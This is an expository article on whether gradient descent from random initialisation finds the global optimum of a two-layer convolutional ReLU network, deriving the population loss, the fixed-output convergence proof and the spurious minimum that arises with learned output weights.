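# Does gradient descent from a random start reach the global optimum of a small two-layer convolutional network?

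## What is the network, and what would it mean for gradient descent to succeed?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The usual method is gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. A constant called the step size controls that distance.

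Gradient descent from a random start works remarkably well on neural networks in practice. This seems odd, because the loss usually has more than one local minimum, and a procedure that only goes downhill cannot leave a bad one. Theorists have therefore looked for networks that are small enough to analyse completely but still contain the ingredients of a real one. One such network has a single convolutional filter, a simple nonlinearity and a second layer that combines the results. Most of the theorems about it date from 2017 to 2019.

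The loss can be pictured as the height of the ground above a map whose coordinates are the weights. This surface is called the loss landscape, and gradient descent moves over it roughly like a drop of water running downhill. A local minimum is the floor of a valley, where no nearby point is lower. The global minimum is the floor of the deepest valley, and a local minimum that is not global is called spurious. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, where the ground is level but rises in some directions and falls in others. Random initialisation means the drop starts at a random point. A minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which gradient descent ends at that minimum, like the catchment area of a valley.

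### Two versions of the network

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to many parts of its input. Here the input consists of k non-overlapping patches Z₁, …, Zₖ of p numbers each. The network multiplies each patch Zᵢ entry by entry with the filter w and adds up the products to get w·Zᵢ. It then applies a ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

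The two versions differ in what happens next. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, studied a network that takes the plain average of the k results:

f(Z; w) = (1/k) Σᵢ σ(w·Zᵢ)

Only the p entries of the filter are open to training, so this is the fixed-output network. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, gave each patch its own output weight aᵢ and trained those as well:

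f(Z; w, a) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(w·Zᵢ)

This is the learned-output network, with p + k trainable numbers. The fixed-output network is the special case in which every aᵢ equals 1/k.

In a small example with k = 2 patches of p = 2 numbers each, the input is (1, 2, 3, −1) and the filter is w = (1, −1).

| Patch | w·Zᵢ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Z₁ = (1, 2) | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Z₂ = (3, −1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 |

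The fixed-output network returns (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The learned-output network with output weights a = (2, 1) returns 2·0 + 1·4 = 4.

### Where the labels and inputs come from

Training needs target outputs, or labels. In the teacher-student setting, a second network of exactly the same form, the teacher, produces the labels from hidden weights w* and a*, and the network being trained, the student, has to match them. A student that copies the teacher's weights has zero loss, so the loss at the global minimum is zero, and any local minimum with positive loss is spurious. Without a teacher, it could be hard to tell whether a positive loss comes from a bad local minimum or from a network too small for its task.

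Suppose the teacher has w* = (1, 0) and a* = (1, 1). On the input above it returns 1 + 3 = 4, the same as the student, although the two networks have different weights. On the input (2, 0, 0, 1) the student returns 4 and the teacher 2. One example therefore settles very little, and a sensible loss has to average over many. The population loss averages over the entire distribution of possible inputs:

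ℓ(w, a) = ½ E[(f(Z; w, a) − f(Z; w*, a*))²]

where E stands for that average. (Brutzkus and Globerson leave out the ½, which changes the height of the landscape but not the position of any minimum.) Using the population loss amounts to assuming unlimited data. Real training works with a finite sample, whose accidents put small bumps of their own into the landscape. The population loss removes them and leaves the shape that comes from the network itself.

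In both papers, the input coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution is unchanged by rotation, so the loss can depend on the two filters only through their lengths and the angle between them, which reduces the problem from p dimensions to a plane. Since the patches share no coordinates, they are independent, so the average of a product of terms from two different patches is the product of their averages.

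Photographs differ from Gaussian inputs: neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and no photograph looks the same after an arbitrary rotation of its pixel values. But some assumption about the inputs is unavoidable, because Brutzkus and Globerson also proved that with arbitrary inputs even the fixed-output network is NP-complete to learn. Researchers still combine a teacher, Gaussian inputs and the population loss. For example, *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) uses them to study fully connected networks, in which every hidden unit has its own weights on the entire input.

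### Scaling freedom and weight normalisation

The learned-output network has a redundancy that the fixed-output network lacks. For any positive number c, σ(ct) = cσ(t), so multiplying the filter by c and dividing all the output weights by c leaves the function unchanged. In the small example, w = (2, −2) with a = (1, ½) computes the same outputs as w = (1, −1) with a = (2, 1). This does not hold for negative c, because a filter pointing in the opposite direction gives a different function, and changing the signs of the output weights cannot restore the original.

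Because of this freedom, each minimum is a curve of equivalent weights rather than a single point. Moving along such a curve leaves the function unchanged, but the gradient with respect to w shrinks by a factor c while the gradient with respect to a grows by the same factor. Gradient descent can therefore take different paths from two starting points that represent the same function.

Du and colleagues removed the redundancy with weight normalisation, which Salimans and Kingma introduced in *Weight Normalization* (2016) to speed up the training of deep networks. The technique expresses a weight vector as a length times a direction, v/‖v‖, and trains the two separately. Du and colleagues set the length to 1, so the filter is w = v/‖v‖ and the scale depends only on the output weights.

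Different values of v can still give the same output, because the length of v no longer affects it. The length does affect how fast the filter turns during training. Salimans and Kingma showed that the gradient with respect to v is always perpendicular to v, so by Pythagoras each step of plain gradient descent lengthens v slightly or leaves its length unchanged. The gradient also contains a factor of 1/‖v‖, and a step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so the filter turns more slowly as v grows.

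*Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that splitting the weights of a fully connected ReLU network into scale and direction preserves critical points (points where the gradient vanishes), local minima and spurious minima, as long as no weight vector is zero. This holds because small neighbourhoods in the old coordinates correspond to small neighbourhoods in the new ones, with the same loss values, and the same reasoning applies to a shared filter.

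### The two averages behind every formula

Expanding the square in the population loss produces products of two ReLU outputs, either one from the student and one from the teacher or both from the same network. Computing the loss therefore requires the average of σ(u·z)σ(w*·z), where z is a Gaussian patch, u is the student's filter scaled to length 1, and w* is the teacher's filter. The filter angle φ is the angle between u and w*, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and π when they point in opposite directions.

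This derivation follows Zimmermann and colleagues, who have verified it in the proof checker Lean. The scaling property of the ReLU lets us pull the length ‖w*‖ out in front. Only the projection of z onto the plane of the two filters matters, and this projection is a two-dimensional Gaussian. We describe it by its distance R from the origin and its direction α, measured from u. The direction is uniform around the circle and independent of R, and the average of R² is 2. The two inner products are then R cos α and, after removing ‖w*‖, R cos(α − φ).

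Both are positive only when α lies between φ − π/2 and π/2, an arc of length π − φ. Everywhere else at least one ReLU returns zero. The average is therefore

(2/2π) ∫ cos α cos(α − φ) dα, taken over that arc.

Since 2 cos α cos(α − φ) = cos φ + cos(2α − φ), the first term contributes (π − φ) cos φ and the second contributes sin φ. With the length back in place, the average for one patch is

‖w*‖ g(φ)/2π, where g(φ) = (π − φ) cos φ + sin φ.

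This function predates both convolutional models. Cho and Saul derived it in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009) as a measure of similarity between inputs, and Brutzkus and Globerson took it from that paper.

Two different patches are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. A standard Gaussian variable passed through a ReLU has mean 1/√(2π). Multiplying two such means, with one scaled by ‖w*‖, gives ‖w*‖/2π, whatever the angle.

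| Filter angle φ | g(φ) | Average, same patch | Average, different patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | π | ‖w*‖/2 | ‖w*‖/2π |
| π/2 | 1 | ‖w*‖/2π | ‖w*‖/2π |
| π | 0 | 0 | ‖w*‖/2π |

In the middle row, the two averages are equal because perpendicular filters produce independent results even on the same patch. At φ = π, the two ReLUs are never both positive. g decreases from φ = 0 to φ = π with slope −(π − φ) sin φ, which is zero at both ends.

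### The population loss written out

What remains is bookkeeping. Write S for the sum of the student's output weights and S* for the sum of the teacher's, and let the teacher's filter have length 1, which the scaling freedom permits. The student's own terms average to 1/2 when a patch meets itself and to 1/2π when it meets another patch, so together they give [(π − 1)‖a‖² + S·S]/2π. The teacher's terms have the same form. The mixed terms give [(g(φ) − 1) a·a* + S·S*]/2π. Putting these into the square yields

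ℓ = (1/4π) [ (π − 1)(‖a‖² + ‖a*‖²) − 2(g(φ) − 1) a·a* + (S − S*)² ]

The inner product a·a* is the output alignment. The filter enters the formula only through g(φ), which is multiplied by the output alignment. The last term compares the two sums and does not depend on the filter.

Du and colleagues misprint the loss in their Theorem 3.1, where the product of the two sums lacks its factor 1/2π. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) print it correctly as Proposition 16 of *Towards Understanding the Importance of Shortcut Connections in Residual Networks*. The loss has to be zero when the student equals the teacher, and the formula above gives zero. The misprinted version gives about −0.84 times the square of S*, but an average of squares can't be negative. The gradient with respect to the output weights, which Du and colleagues print next, has the right factor.

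We can now compute the small example's exact loss. Its filter (1, −1) has length √2, so normalising it changes the output weights to (2√2, √2). The angle to the teacher's filter (1, 0) is π/4, where g is about 2.373. The two output-weight vectors have squared lengths 10 and 2, their entries sum to 4.243 and 2, and the output alignment is 3√2 ≈ 4.243. The bracket is 25.70 − 11.65 + 5.03 = 19.08, and dividing by 4π gives a loss of about 1.52. The two inputs tried earlier had individual losses of 0 and 2.

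### Existence, reach and probability

For the learned-output network, success means that the filter angle tends to 0 and the output weights tend to the teacher's. Statements about whether this happens differ in strength and are easy to confuse.

Whether a spurious minimum exists depends only on the loss landscape, not on the algorithm or starting point. Safran and Shamir (2017) showed in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that such minima exist for fully connected networks with between 6 and 20 hidden units. The learned-output network also has one.

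Whether gradient descent reaches such a minimum depends on the path it takes as well as on the shape of the loss landscape. It may still succeed when a spurious minimum exists, because the basin of that minimum may be so small that hardly any run ends there. The absence of spurious minima does not ensure success either, since descent can linger near a saddle point for a very long time. Zimmermann and colleagues, whose main theorem rules out a class of spurious minima, note that it does not imply that any particular algorithm converges.

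The chance of success is the share of random starts that fall in the basin of the global minimum, so it depends on the starting distribution as well as the loss landscape. Huang and colleagues estimated such shares by following 10,000 random starts in fully connected networks. When the teacher and student each had 17 hidden units, many runs stopped at positive losses clustered around a few distinct values. When the student had two extra units, the final losses clustered near zero.

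Proofs usually give only a lower bound on the share of random starts from which gradient descent succeeds. Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, showed that for a single ReLU unit, gradient descent from a suitably small random start recovers the teacher with probability at least (1 − ε)/2, where a smaller ε requires a smaller start. This bound is just under one half. Du and colleagues argue similarly. The full basin of the global minimum is hard to describe, so they identify a simpler region inside it and bound the chance of starting there. The true success rate can be higher than these bounds, and finding out how much higher takes either a sharper proof or a count of actual runs.

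## Does gradient descent succeed when only the filter is learned?

Gradient descent succeeds from almost every start when the patches do not overlap and the inputs are Gaussian. Brutzkus and Globerson proved in 2017 that, under these conditions and with the output layer fixed, it approaches the teacher's filter in a polynomial number of steps. To their knowledge, this was the first guarantee that gradient descent finds the global optimum of a convolutional network with ReLUs. The loss has a suboptimal critical point, but it is a saddle, and only a filter that starts out pointing exactly opposite to the teacher's is certain to stay on the line that leads to it.

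### The loss as an average of k errors

Let D be the student's error on one patch, σ(w·Z) − σ(w*·Z). The network's error is the plain average of k such errors, which are independent and have the same distribution. Squaring that average gives k² products. Of these, k pair a patch with itself and the rest pair two different patches, so

ℓ(w) = (1/k) E[D²] + ((k − 1)/k) (E[D])²

where, from the formulas of the previous section,

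E[D²] = ½‖w‖² + ½‖w*‖² − ‖w‖‖w*‖ g(φ)/π

E[D] = (‖w‖ − ‖w*‖)/√(2π)

The loss follows Brutzkus and Globerson's convention, which omits the factor ½. E[D²] is the loss of a single ReLU neuron and the only term that depends on the filter's angle, since E[D] depends only on the filter's length. E[D²] is multiplied by 1/k because random errors on different patches partly cancel in the average, but an error in the mean does not cancel. With many patches, a filter of the right length therefore has a small loss whatever its direction.

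The gradient is a combination of the two filters:

∇ℓ(w) = (1/k) [ (1 + (k − 1)/π − (‖w*‖/‖w‖)(k − 1 + sin φ)/π) w − (1 − φ/π) w* ]

If w and w* lie on different lines, the gradient is zero only when the coefficients of w and w* are both zero. But the coefficient of w* is zero only at φ = π, where the two filters lie on the same line. So every critical point away from the origin is on the line through w*. At φ = 0, the gradient is zero only at w = w*. At φ = π, the w* term drops out, and the remaining term is zero at only one length of w. The origin must be checked separately because the loss has a kink there. For k above 1, the loss falls in every direction from the origin, so the origin is a local maximum.

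Brutzkus and Globerson's complete list for k > 1 is therefore:

- a local maximum at w = 0, where the loss is not differentiable
- the unique global minimum at w = w*
- a degenerate saddle at w = −((k − 1)/(k + π − 1)) w*

There is no spurious minimum, for any number of patches.

With k = 4, the saddle is at −3/(3 + π) w*, about −0.488 w*. Taking ‖w*‖ = 1, E[D²] is ½(0.239 + 1) = 0.619 and (E[D])² is 0.512²/(2π) = 0.042, so the loss is 0.619/4 + ¾ × 0.042 ≈ 0.186. A network that always outputs 0 has loss 0.5/4 + ¾ × 0.159 ≈ 0.244. The saddle's filter points the opposite way from w*, but it has a lower loss than the zero network because it gets part of the average output right. In general, a saddle at −s w* has loss (1 + s)/(2k), which gives the following values.

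| Patches k | Position of the saddle | Loss at the saddle | Loss of the zero network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.241 w* | 0.310 | 0.330 |
| 4 | −0.488 w* | 0.186 | 0.244 |
| 16 | −0.827 w* | 0.057 | 0.180 |
| 100 | −0.969 w* | 0.010 | 0.163 |

At k = 100, a filter pointing in exactly the opposite direction to the correct one still has a loss about 94% lower than the zero network's. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the filter has the right direction.

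### Why the saddle needs its own argument

Saddles don't usually stop gradient descent. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that, from a random start, gradient descent with a small enough step size has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle. A saddle is strict if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has at least one negative eigenvalue there, which means the loss curves downwards in some direction. Near such a point, each step multiplies the displacement from the saddle along a direction of curvature h by 1 − λh, where λ is the step size. If h is negative, this factor exceeds 1 and the displacement grows exponentially.

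Brutzkus and Globerson could not use this theorem because it requires a twice continuously differentiable loss and strict saddles. Their loss has a kink at the origin, and their saddle is not strict. They call it degenerate, meaning that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue and at least one zero eigenvalue. The curvature is positive along the line through w* and zero in the p − 1 perpendicular directions, so the factor 1 − λh is 1 in those directions.

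Turning the filter away from the saddle lowers the loss, but only to third order in the turning angle. For a small angle β = π − φ between the filter and the exactly backwards direction, g(φ) is about β³/3. With k = 4 and the filter at the saddle's length, turning it by 0.1 radians (about 6°) lowers the loss by only 0.000013, and turning it by a full radian lowers the loss by 0.012.

Degenerate saddles can trap gradient descent. For example, x² + y³ has a degenerate saddle at the origin, and gradient descent from any nearby point with y > 0 converges to it, even though the function takes lower values at negative y. Showing that this doesn't happen to the filter requires an argument about its whole path.

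### Why the filter turns the right way

One step of gradient descent gives

wₜ₊₁ = c wₜ + (λ/k)(1 − φ/π) w*

where the number c collects everything that multiplies wₜ. Brutzkus and Globerson show that c is positive whenever λ < 1. Multiplying a vector by a positive number leaves its direction alone, and adding a non-negative multiple of w* turns it towards w*. So the filter angle shrinks at every step, unless it is already 0 or exactly π.

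For example, take k = 4, w* = (1, 0), w = (0, 1) and λ = ½. The gradient is (−0.125, 0.170), and the new filter is (0.0625, 0.915). Its angle to w* is 86.1°, down from 90°.

A shrinking angle isn't enough, because the filter might still collapse to the origin, where the gradient jumps. The number c prevents this. The length of c wₜ is a weighted average of the current length and a target length,

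‖w*‖ (k − 1 + sin φ)/(k + π − 1)

With k = 4, the target length rises from 0.488 (the saddle's length) at φ = π to 0.651 at φ = π/2. A filter shorter than the target grows. Adding the multiple of w* lengthens the filter further if φ is below π/2. If φ is above π/2, adding it can shorten the filter, but it doesn't change the filter's distance from the line through w*, so the filter can't become shorter than that distance.

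Brutzkus and Globerson use this to show that, for λ < ½, the filter's length never falls below the smallest of ‖w₀‖ sin φ₀, ‖w*‖ sin² φ₀/(πα) and ‖w*‖/8. Here w₀ is the starting filter, φ₀ is the starting angle, and α = (k + π − 1)/(πk). All three quantities are positive if φ₀ is strictly between 0 and π.

Gradient descent can still be slow near the saddle. Each step increases β by roughly λβ sin β ‖w*‖/(πk‖w‖), which is proportional to β² when β is small. The escape time is therefore proportional to 1/β₀, where β₀ is the initial β. Near a strict saddle, it would grow only with the logarithm of 1/β₀.

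### From a small gradient to the right filter

What remains is to show that the gradient becomes small, and that it can be small only near w*.

Away from the origin, the gradient changes at a bounded rate, so there is a constant L such that a step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2L). Because the loss cannot fall below zero, the squared gradient norms along the whole path add up to at most 2Lℓ(w₀), so some gradient has norm below ε within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε².

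The part of the gradient perpendicular to w comes entirely from the w* term, so with ‖w*‖ = 1,

‖∇ℓ(w)‖ ≥ (1 − φ/π) sin φ / k

Suppose the angle φ is at most π(1 − δ) at the start. The angle never grows, so the gradient is at least δ sin(πδ)/k as long as φ stays above π/2. If the gradient is below that value, φ must therefore be at most π/2. In that range, the same inequality implies that sin φ is at most 2k times the gradient, and the rest of the formula then implies that the filter's length is close to 1.

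The result is Theorem 5.2 of Brutzkus and Globerson. Assume ‖w*‖ = 1. For any δ > 0 and any ε with 0 < ε < δ sin(πδ)/k, there is a step size λ between 0 and 1 such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, gradient descent from a random point on the unit sphere reaches a filter with loss at most O(ε) in O(1/ε²) iterations. The O(ε) hides a factor linear in the input dimension, kp. (That factor is avoidable: the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so ℓ(w) ≤ ‖w − w*‖².)

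Only the starting point is random, and the starting angle is at most π(1 − δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. When the filter has two entries (p = 2), the angle is uniform and the probability is exactly 1 − δ. In higher dimensions, random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular, so the probability is higher. For δ = 0.1, the share of starts with an angle above π(1 − δ) is 10% for p = 2, about 2.4% for p = 3 and less than one in 100,000 for p = 10. The statement requires p ≥ 2, because a filter with one entry starts at an angle of π half the time.

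The proof's constants are very conservative. For k = 4 and δ = 0.1, the three length bounds are 0.309, 0.062 and 0.125. The straight line between two successive filters can pass closer to the origin than either filter, so Brutzkus and Globerson multiply the smallest bound by cos(φ₀/2), here 0.156, to get M = 0.0097. Their formula L = 1 + 3/M then gives L ≈ 309 and a step size of about 0.003. The starting loss is at most 0.25 and ε must be below 0.0077, so the bound is about 2 × 309 × 0.25/0.0077² ≈ 2.6 million steps. The turning rate above suggests that a step size near ½ would turn the filter from 162° to 90° in only a few dozen steps. Close to w*, the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is 1/k, so the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step, much faster than the theorem's 1/ε² rate.

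### What sharing the filter adds

With k = 1, the network is a single ReLU neuron. For this case, *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* gives a success probability of just under one half. Tian's proof tracks the distance between w and w* under infinitesimally small steps. This distance shrinks if w starts inside the ball around w* whose surface passes through the origin, so a path that starts in the ball stays in it. The ball's surface is almost flat near the origin, so the ball contains almost half of a small cloud of random starts centered there. But the ball fills only 2⁻ᵖ of a cloud whose radius is twice ‖w*‖.

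This proof's bound of just under one half understates how often gradient descent succeeds. For starts outside the ball, a shrinking distance to w* does not rule out passing through the origin. Brutzkus and Globerson's bounds on the angle and length do rule this out, and since their proof also covers k = 1, they raise the guaranteed probability of success to 1 − δ. Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, later used a shrinking angle for the single neuron too. With infinitesimal steps, they proved that the distance to w* decays exponentially, and that under a standard Gaussian initialisation the chance of a bad start is exponentially small in p.

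Sharing the filter over several patches adds the term (E[D])², which pushes the filter's length towards ‖w*‖ even when the filter points away from w*. In a single neuron, a filter pointing exactly opposite to w* shrinks to zero. With k = 4, the filter −0.1 w* instead grows to −0.488 w*, and nearby filters also move away from w* at first. Tian's argument based on distance therefore fails for these starting points, but the argument based on the angle still works.

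Sharing also makes the filter turn more slowly. The pull towards w* has a factor of 1/k, whereas the length is corrected at a rate α, which approaches 1/π as k grows. At k = 100, length errors near w* shrink over 30 times as fast as direction errors.

### What the theorem leaves out

Brutzkus and Globerson use the exact gradient of the population loss and leave finite samples to future work. *Tight Sample Complexity of Learning One-hidden-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) proves convergence from finitely many noisy examples, but for a modified algorithm that replaces the derivative of the ReLU with a constant. Label noise that has mean zero and is independent of the input matters only when samples are finite, because it adds its variance to the population loss and leaves the gradient unchanged.

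The theorem also assumes average pooling, whereas many practical networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest filtered value. *An Optimization and Generalization Analysis for Max-Pooling Networks* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2020) proves a convergence result for max pooling, but for a different task, in which a network with many filters, trained one layer at a time, classifies inputs built from orthogonal patterns.

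Even adding a trainable constant inside a single ReLU can make gradient descent fail, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) showed in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*. Theorists are still working out the loss landscape for two neurons, as in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026).

The proof depends most directly on the fixed second layer. All the output weights here are 1/k, so the factor 1/k in front of w* is the output alignment a·a*. This alignment stays positive, so every step turns the filter towards w*. If the student also learns its output weights, the alignment can be negative, and then the same kind of step turns the filter away from w*.

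## Why does a spurious minimum appear when the output weights are learned too?

Learned output weights can partly compensate for a filter that points the wrong way. When the filter is reversed, the best output weights often have a negative output alignment, in which case any small turn towards the teacher's filter raises the loss. The reversed filter is usually a local minimum if the teacher's output weights have mixed signs. If those weights are all equal, it is only a saddle, as it is in the fixed-output network.

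### Where the gradient vanishes

Du and colleagues derived the gradient of the population loss for the weight-normalised network. With ‖w*‖ = 1, its two parts are

∇ₐℓ = (1/2π) [ (11ᵀ + (π − 1)I) a − (11ᵀ + (g(φ) − 1)I) a* ]

∇ᵥℓ = −(1/(2π‖v‖)) (a·a*) (π − φ) (I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²) w*

Here I is the identity matrix and 1 is the column of k ones, so 11ᵀ is the k × k matrix of ones. The last bracket in the second line removes the part of w* along v and leaves a vector of length sin φ. The filter's gradient therefore has length |a·a*| (π − φ) sin φ/(2π‖v‖), which is zero if the filter is correct (φ = 0), if it is exactly reversed (φ = π), or if the output alignment a·a* is zero.

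At a stationary point, the gradient for the output weights has to vanish as well. At φ = 0, g equals π, the two matrices in the first line are identical, and the only solution is a = a*. At φ = π, g is zero and the solution is

ã = (11ᵀ + (π − 1)I)⁻¹ (11ᵀ − I) a*

The spurious minimum is the second stationary point in Du and colleagues' Lemma 5.1. The lemma excludes points with zero output alignment, which are the saddles between the two solutions.

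To simplify the formula for ã, we split a* into its average and the deviations of its entries from that average. The matrix 11ᵀ multiplies a vector of equal entries by k and sends the deviations to zero, because they sum to zero. So the average of ã is (k − 1)/(k + π − 1) times the teacher's average, and its deviations are −1/(π − 1) ≈ −0.467 times the teacher's. The first factor also fixes the position of the saddle in the fixed-output network. The second is new, and its minus sign makes a spurious minimum possible, because the average contributes a positive amount to the output alignment (for k above 1) and the deviations contribute a negative amount.

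### Why the reversed network is partly right

A ReLU is half of a straight line plus half of an absolute value:

σ(t) = (t + |t|)/2

Let tᵢ = w*·Zᵢ be the teacher's filtered patches. The teacher's output is then ½ Σ a*ᵢtᵢ + ½ Σ a*ᵢ|tᵢ|. If both the filter and the output weights are negated, the first sum stays the same because the two minus signs cancel. The second sum changes sign because |−tᵢ| = |tᵢ|, which leaves only the minus sign from the output weights. The negated network therefore matches the teacher's linear term but has the wrong sign on the absolute-value term.

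The loss is the sum of the errors in the two halves. Under Gaussian inputs, t is as likely as −t, so a linear function of the input is uncorrelated with a function that takes the same value at t and −t. Zimmermann and colleagues use this to split the loss of a fully connected ReLU network into a linear error and an absolute-value error. The split applies here because the convolutional network is a fully connected network whose hidden units share one filter and read different patches.

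When k = 2 and a* = (1, −1), the teacher computes σ(t₁) − σ(t₂). The linear half contributes 0.25 to the zero network's loss, and the absolute-value half contributes 0.0908. If the student has the reversed filter and output weights −c a*, its linear error is 0.25(1 − c)² and its absolute-value error is 0.0908(1 + c)². Increasing c from zero reduces the larger error and increases the smaller one. Their sum is smallest at c = 1/(π − 1) ≈ 0.467, which agrees with the formula for ã.

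| Student | Linear error | Absolute-value error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights zero | 0.2500 | 0.0908 | 0.3408 |
| Reversed filter, a = (−0.467, 0.467) | 0.0710 | 0.1955 | 0.2665 |
| Reversed filter, a = (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.3634 | 0.3634 |
| Teacher's weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss at the stationary point is about 0.267, which is 78% of the loss of a network that outputs zero for every input. Reversing the output weights at full strength would give a higher loss than that network's.

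The reversed student follows the teacher's general trend, increasing with t₁ and decreasing with t₂, but it responds only to negative values of t₁ and t₂, whereas the teacher responds only to positive ones. For t₁ = 1 and t₂ = −1, the teacher returns 1 and the student 0.467, which is too small but has the right sign. For t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 1, the teacher again returns 1, but the student returns 0 because both of its ReLUs are off. For t₁ = −1 and t₂ = −2, the teacher returns 0 and the student 0.467.

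The spurious minimum depends on the linear half of σ. Since σ(−t) = σ(t) − t, a student with the reversed filter and a = a* lacks only the linear function Σ a*ᵢtᵢ. If we added a trainable linear function of the input to the student, it could supply this missing term, and the reversed filter would be a perfect solution. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that such an addition removes a class of spurious minima from fully connected networks, but their theorem requires non-negative output weights and teacher filters that lie in one plane, so it does not cover the teacher with a* = (1, −1).

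Huang and colleagues found similar compensation in fully connected networks with fixed output weights. The spurious minima in those networks form families that differ in how many of the student's hidden units point away from the teacher's. The remaining units change direction to offset the error, which keeps the misdirected units from turning back. In the convolutional network, all k units share a filter, so they can only reverse together, and the output weights compensate instead.

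### When the reversed point is a minimum

The reversed point is a minimum only if no small change of the weights lowers the loss. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent can converge to the reversed point, but only for teachers whose output weights add up to nearly zero. The exact condition follows from the formula for the loss.

The condition depends on a single property of the teacher, the sum ratio

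r = (Σ a*ᵢ)² / ‖a*‖²

The quantity r is 0 if the teacher's output weights a* sum to zero and k if they are all equal. The average of the weights accounts for a share r/k of the squared length of a*, and their deviations from that average account for the remaining 1 − r/k.

For each filter angle, let the output weights take the values that minimise the loss at that angle. Setting ∇ₐℓ to zero gives a vector whose average is (k + g − 1)/(k + π − 1) times the teacher's and whose deviations are (g − 1)/(π − 1) times the teacher's. Its output alignment is therefore

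a·a* = ‖a*‖² [ (r/k)(k + g − 1)/(k + π − 1) + (1 − r/k)(g − 1)/(π − 1) ]

This is a straight line in g with positive slope, and it crosses zero at

g_c = (k + π − 1 − πr)/(k + π − 1 − r)

With the output weights held still, the loss changes with g at the rate −a·a*/2π, since the filter enters the loss only through the product of g and the output alignment. Letting the output weights readjust makes no difference to this rate, because they are already at their best values and small changes in them have no first-order effect. So as g increases, the slope of the loss falls steadily from positive to negative as g passes g_c. The loss is a downward parabola with its peak at g_c:

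ℓ(g) = C (π − g)(π + g − 2g_c), where C = ‖a*‖² (k + π − 1 − r) / (4π(π − 1)(k + π − 1))

A downward parabola on an interval can have minima only at the ends. The end at g = π is the teacher, with zero loss. The other end, at g = 0, is the reversed filter, and it is a minimum exactly when the peak lies inside the interval, so that the loss rises as g leaves zero. This requires g_c > 0, which means

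r < (k + π − 1)/π

The parabola describes only networks whose output weights are optimal for their filter, but the condition for a spurious minimum is the same when all weights can vary. With the filter exactly reversed, ã is the unique best choice of output weights. Turning the filter then adds −g(φ)(a·a*)/2π to the loss. If ã·a* is negative, a·a* is also negative for all output weights a close to ã. Since g is never negative, no nearby network has a lower loss. If ã·a* is positive, a small turn lowers the loss. At the threshold, where ã·a* is zero, the loss falls as g increases if the output weights adjust, so the reversed point is not a minimum.

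Setting g to zero in the parabola also gives the loss at the spurious minimum. This loss is (π − 2)/(4(π − 1)) ≈ 0.133 times ‖a*‖² when the teacher's output weights sum to zero, and it rises with r to ‖a*‖²/4 at the threshold. As in the fixed-output network, the loss can still be low when the filter is reversed. With k = 100 and r = 25, it is about 90% below the zero network's loss.

### Which teachers have a spurious minimum

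If all the teacher's output weights are equal, r = k. When k is above 1, this exceeds the threshold, so the reversed point is a saddle. It represents the same function, up to scale, as the saddle of the fixed-output network.

Reversing the sign of a single output weight can be enough to create a spurious minimum. For k = 4, the teacher with a* = (1, 1, 1, −1) has r = 4/4 = 1, which is below the threshold of 1.95. A spurious minimum can also appear when the teacher has no negative weights. A teacher that uses only one of its four patches, with a* = (1, 0, 0, 0), also has r = 1, and its reversed point has output weights of about (−0.228, 0.239, 0.239, 0.239). With two equally weighted patches, r rises to 2, above the threshold, and the spurious minimum disappears.

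To see how common the condition is, suppose the vector a* points in a uniformly random direction. Its sum ratio averages 1 for any number of patches, while the threshold grows roughly as k/π.

| Patches k | Spurious minimum if r is below | Share of random teachers with a spurious minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 60% |
| 4 | 1.95 | 81% |
| 16 | 5.77 | 99% |
| 100 | 32.5 | over 99.9% |

With many patches, a teacher therefore has no spurious minimum only in the special case where most of the output weight has the same sign and is spread over a good part of the patches. Average pooling is the extreme example. The simulations of Du and colleagues are consistent with the threshold, with a reported success rate of 1 for every setting in which r lies above it.

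Some later papers leave out the condition. Proposition 1 of Liu and colleagues lists the reversed point as a spurious optimum for every a*, but its proof cites Du and colleagues, whose theorem applies only when r is small. *Towards Understanding the Importance of Noise in Training Neural Networks* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2019) informally restates the same theorem as convergence to the spurious minimum with probability at least 1/4 for any teacher. Both statements are false for a* = (1, 1, 1, 1), which has no spurious minimum. The error does not affect either paper's main theorems, which give conditions for reaching the global minimum and hold whether or not a spurious one exists.

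In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) proved a condition of the same kind for a closely related network, which replaces the ReLU with a step function that returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. They showed that the reversed filter gives a spurious minimum if r < (k + 1)/2, and that otherwise the loss has neither spurious minima nor saddles. Their proof also depends on the sign of the output alignment at the reversed point, and the calculation above gives their threshold when we insert the averages for a step function.

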